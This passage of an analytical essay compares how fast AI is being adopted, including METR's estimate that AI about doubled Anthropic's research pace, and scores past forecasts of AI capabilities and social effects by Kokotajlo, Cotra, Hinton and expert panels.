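The revenue figures above imply roughly a fifteenfold rise over 2024 and 2025 (3.2 × 4.7), while the share of American employees using AI at work only doubled between 2023 and 2025. The comparison is loose, because much of the revenue comes from consumers and from other countries, but it suggests that some customers are using AI far more heavily, even though average hours per user have been flat.

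We can also compare AI with the electric motor, using the logistic curve from the history of diffusion. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of American workers using AI rose from 33% to 45%. If the share eventually reaches 100%, the speed parameter is

b = [ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.33/0.67)] / 1.75 ≈ 0.29 a year.

The logistic growth rate, b, was about 0.147 for motors in American factories. A rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/b years, which is 15 years for AI and 30 for motors. Most of the 265 innovations that Manuelli and Seshadri mention took 15 to 30 years, so AI is at the fast end of the normal range. The comparison also makes AI's spread look faster because the two measures differ. The figures for motors are shares of all the power that factories used, which is closer to measuring how heavily factories used them, while the AI figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question a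 week as a full user.

### The AI laboratories

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can build human-level AI in an "ivory tower". If AI needs experience of the outside world to improve, slow adoption will also slow the technology. But if a company can make most of the progress internally, its models may improve much faster than customers can put them to use.

AI laboratories are also where AI faces the fewest barriers. Their employees already program, need no licence and can check many results automatically. They also get new models first and have a lot of computing power. If AI didn't speed up work there, we could hardly expect it to do much in hospitals or ministries. A speed-up in the laboratories is weaker evidence about other workplaces, because laboratories lack most of the usual obstacles.

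The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR's staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their estimates compare Anthropic's recent pace of improvement with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

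| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

These results all come from tasks with clear instructions and easily graded answers. The acceleration may also look larger than it is, because Anthropic seems to have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that although the results from public models alone could fit a single jump, those from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

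METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times the old rate. At the ends of METR's range, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6.

Anthropic's employees feel much faster than that. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. But a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest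 alone, the total doubles when

1 / (1 − f + f/12) = 2, so f ≈ 0.55.

The remaining 45% might be waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast as before. To speed it up much more, AI would have to take over some of the remaining work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the details about bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

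This uncertainty matters because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that one of its indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to tell exactly when it passes two.

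By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

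The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps with many steps, which could be true even if the overall pace has changed little. A company also has reason to understate self-improvement in a safety report and to overstate it in an interview about its products. The safety report deserves more weight because it gives more detail, but it describes the situation at an earlier date.

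In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code to run finished models. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, the overall figure will reach 80% around August 2027. This projection uses only two data points, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) also warned that bottlenecks would probably make overall progress slower than progress on individual tasks.

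These results are compatible if AI now helps a great deal with parts of the research while the other parts still limit overall progress. They also show that low barriers speed adoption. Anthropic probably got a substantial gain from AI agents within a year or two of their becoming useful, whereas electric motors took about two decades to go from engineers' first reports of large gains to a surge in national productivity.

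### What each side should expect to see

Both camps accept that models will keep improving, so another impressive benchmark result would do little to settle the argument. They should expect different things elsewhere:

| Where to look | If the old delays repeat | If AI spreads much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of use at work | Rises gradually over a decade or more | Multiplies within a few years, mostly through agents |
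| Firms' response to an agent that can do a whole job | Years of trials and redesign | Use in place of new staff within a year or two |
| Regulated professions | Rules hold, and the gap with unregulated work widens | Rules loosen soon after the systems prove reliable |
| AI research | The speed-up levels off as bottlenecks take over | Several companies go well beyond a doubling |

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that the world in 2027 will look pretty much as it did in 2025. Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, and perhaps to come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

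Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics could both turn out to be right, because a laboratory could automate its research while most offices carry on as before. Rapid change in workplaces that have rules, old systems and cautious managers would be harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Their critics would have more trouble if firms took ten years to use a widely available agent that met employers' standards for whole jobs.

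## How past forecasts of AI's effects have turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor make few dated predictions about society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that AI's social effects three to five years from now are "anyone's guess" and that technical capabilities are easier to predict. Enough forecasts of social effects and of capabilities have reached their target dates to allow a rough check.

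### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He described 2022, assumed that his description had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He later founded the AI Futures Project and used the same method as lead author of *AI 2027*. Ten of his main predictions:

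| Kind | Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers tune models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | 2022 | Right |
| Technical | Nobody trains substantially bigger models | 2024 | Wrong |
| Technical | Progress comes from letting models run longer before they answer | 2025 | Right |
| Technical | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Happened in 2022, by a different method |
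| Technical | AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Right |
| Social | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Happened, but the controls began in 2022 |
| Social | New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| Social | AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into ideological territories | 2024–26 | Mostly wrong |
| Social | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Right, but too low |
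| Social | AI has not yet sped up world economic growth | 2026 | Roughly right |

If a prediction of the right event at the wrong time earns half a mark, the technical predictions score 3½ out of 5 and the social ones 2½. Kokotajlo made many claims about propaganda, and counting each one separately would widen the gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say the social ones were "overall not directionally correct", which they say he conceded in a podcast. He conceded less in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He agreed that he had basically got propaganda wrong, but was still very unsure how much of it there is because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He denied having overestimated AI's spread into society and thought he had slightly underestimated it.

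Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict seems too harsh. Kokotajlo did well in predicting how many people would use AI and that it would have no visible effect on growth. He also wrote that many people would treat chatbots as friends, one of the effects that Narayanan and Kapoor say surprised most observers. His worst misses depended on what a fairly small number of organisations decided to do. For example, he told Collier that he had expected technology companies to go on moderating in favour of the left, which would drive conservatives to build their own internet. Instead many companies lost interest and some switched sides, which better knowledge of AI wouldn't have helped him predict.

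*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), written by someone else, had already graded his 35 predictions for 2022–24. The yearly scores add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. Of the 19 predictions for the first two years, 2 were wrong, compared with 5 of the 16 for 2024. The 2024 predictions looked furthest ahead and also involved the most politics, so we can't tell which made them harder to get right.

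One good essay is also weak evidence that anyone can forecast AI's effects reliably. People still discuss it because it turned out well, and Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get some of the exact years right. His most dramatic predictions can't be checked yet. In his unfinished draft of the next chapter, AI takes over in 2027.

### How far off the capability forecasts were

By early March, Cotra considered her January 2026 forecast of AI capabilities much too low. METR's time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she had raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. She changed her guess to over 100 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

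The horizon of about one working week that METR reported in November lies between her two guesses, although it comes from a different set of tasks. If a week is 40 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, her January forecast was behind by

3.6 × log₂(40/24) ≈ 2.7 months.

So a forecast that looked badly wrong within two months was off by about one season's progress.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published in August, Cotra scored ten predictions she had also made about specific tasks. In each of five areas, she had named one task she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and one it probably wouldn't. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics. Several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. But she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday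 party from start to finish, and organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Capability forecasts have been too high as well. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. She expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to triple that year, and it grew roughly five- to sevenfold, depending on the starting figure.

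A larger record comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
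|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This forecast depended on what people would build and pay for, so it is closer to a forecast of AI's effects than a forecast of benchmark scores is.

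The most direct comparison of technical and economic forecasts comes from 111 questions about AI that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by then. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores. They had slightly overestimated economic indicators, but by so little that it could easily have been chance. On this evidence, the economic forecasts were less biased than the technical ones.

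### Radiologists and the 47%

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years. Deena Mousa reviewed what happened next in a 2025 article for the magazine Works in Progress. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The rise was only about 9% after inflation, but Hinton's remark implied a steep fall in pay.

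Hinton later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, meaning only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even a correct forecast about images would have been a poor guide to jobs. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that instantly and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle

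1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.6 times

as many patients. Hospitals would then need about a third fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, but the number of scans has kept growing. Anyone could have found out in 2016 how radiologists spent their day.

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published a well-known estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on nine measures of how much each job needs dexterity, creativity and social skill.

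American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that writers had often described as threatened, and found little sign that those occupations were losing jobs faster than before.

This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who said they weren't estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. They forecast capability, but many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. Their two-decade forecast period also runs until 2033. But the capability forecast has its own problems. It treated creativity as a barrier to automation and gave writers only about a 4% chance of being automated, while exposure scores from 2023 rank writing among the most exposed work. Even so, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2013 framework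 as still the standard baseline for classifying which occupations computers might automate.

### Panels that ask about both

Karger and colleagues asked the same people for both kinds of forecast, which is the best way to compare them. They surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents forecast the American economy, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the economy again under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

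The median forecast in all five groups was economic growth of 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official forecasts of about 2%. If AI progressed rapidly, the expert groups together expected growth of around 4%, and economists alone expected 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

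The gap between economists and people at AI companies was small compared with the disagreements within each group. The design also shows whether forecasters disagree about the chance of rapid progress or about its effect on growth. Suppose all forecasters expect 2% growth unless progress is rapid. If two of them expect 4% in the rapid case but give it chances of 50% and 20%, they will forecast 3.0% and 2.4%. If two others both give it a 30% chance but expect growth of 10% and 3% if it happens, they will forecast 4.4% and 2.3%, which are much further apart.

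Karger and colleagues found that most of experts' disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects would remain even if they all knew exactly what AI would be able to do in 2030. They disagree mainly about how a given level of capability would affect the economy. Agreement wouldn't make their forecasts right, but this is the clearest evidence so far that forecasting capabilities is only a small part of forecasting AI's effects.

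The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. At about the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a year later. Neither probability was absurd, but few of these people can have expected an answer so soon.

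Time horizons also grew faster than the panel predicted, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still about what it was for GPT-5, November's 40 hours at 50% success corresponds to roughly seven hours at 80%, close to the eight hours the median expert had expected by 2030.

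Most of the panel's forecasts of AI's effects cannot be scored yet because they concern dates too far ahead. Experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did, which is their most likely outcome, and another 35% chance that it will matter more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they give a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next round, which was about benefits, including a possible ten-year increase in life expectancy. Cybercrime losses will provide one of the few early checks. American victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert forecast for 2026 is $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

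### Why effects might be harder to forecast

Test scores often follow smooth trends. Cotra could start from six years of time-horizon measurements, whereas nobody in 2021 had a similar series for political propaganda written by AI. But many effects have a trend too, usually a nearly flat one. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that assumed no change nor one that extended the current trend.

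An accurate forecast of effects may therefore show very little skill. One way to measure skill is

1 − (forecaster's error / error from assuming no change).

The longest horizon was about 5 hours when Cotra made her forecast, so a forecast of no change would have missed the later figure of 40 hours by three doublings. Cotra missed by 0.74 of a doubling, which gives her a skill score of about 0.75 relative to that baseline. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI would not visibly speed up growth by 2026, but a forecast of no change would also have been right, so he gets no credit for skill. A better test of forecasting skill would need an effect that breaks the trend, and few forecasts have predicted such effects.

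Social predictions are also harder to score. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, but a looser question would have been settled within days. Vague wording can make a forecaster's record look worse or better, so it makes comparisons less reliable but doesn't show that effects are less predictable.

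Forecasts can also change what people do, which Sarma and colleagues list among the obstacles to checking them. In a survey of Canadian medical students that Bo Gong and colleagues reported in 2019, one in six of those who would otherwise have put radiology first said worries about AI stopped them from considering it. If enough students are put off, radiologists become scarce and their pay rises, which is the opposite of what Hinton implied. American programmes still offered more places than ever, so this probably wasn't the main cause of the shortage. Warnings about election manipulation may also have led platforms and officials to prepare.

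Capability forecasts, by contrast, tend to be self-fulfilling. A forecast that bigger models will be better attracts investment, which pays for bigger models. Such forecasts could therefore look accurate partly because people acted on them.

### Whether the record is long enough

Far too few cases have resolved to show whether forecasters predict AI's capabilities more accurately than its effects. If forecasters got 80% of capability questions and 60% of effects questions right, a study would need about 80 resolved questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The questions would also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Four of the tournament's AI results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, and most of Kokotajlo's errors about politics share one mistaken assumption.

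Famous predictions are a biased sample too. People remember Hinton's remark because it was so wrong, and they hear much less about economists who predicted in 2016 that hospitals would keep hiring radiologists.

The record supports a narrower claim than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Forecasters have made large errors about capabilities, often by being too cautious, but these were mostly errors about timing. When they forecast AI's effects on radiologists and propaganda, they were wrong about whether the effect would happen at all, or even about its direction. Broad economic forecasts have held up fairly well so far, mainly because little has changed.

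Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The predicted date for the full automation of labour moved by 48 years.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some on AI and the labour force. The results may still not show whose longer-run forecasts to trust, because participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on the chance of a catastrophe this century.
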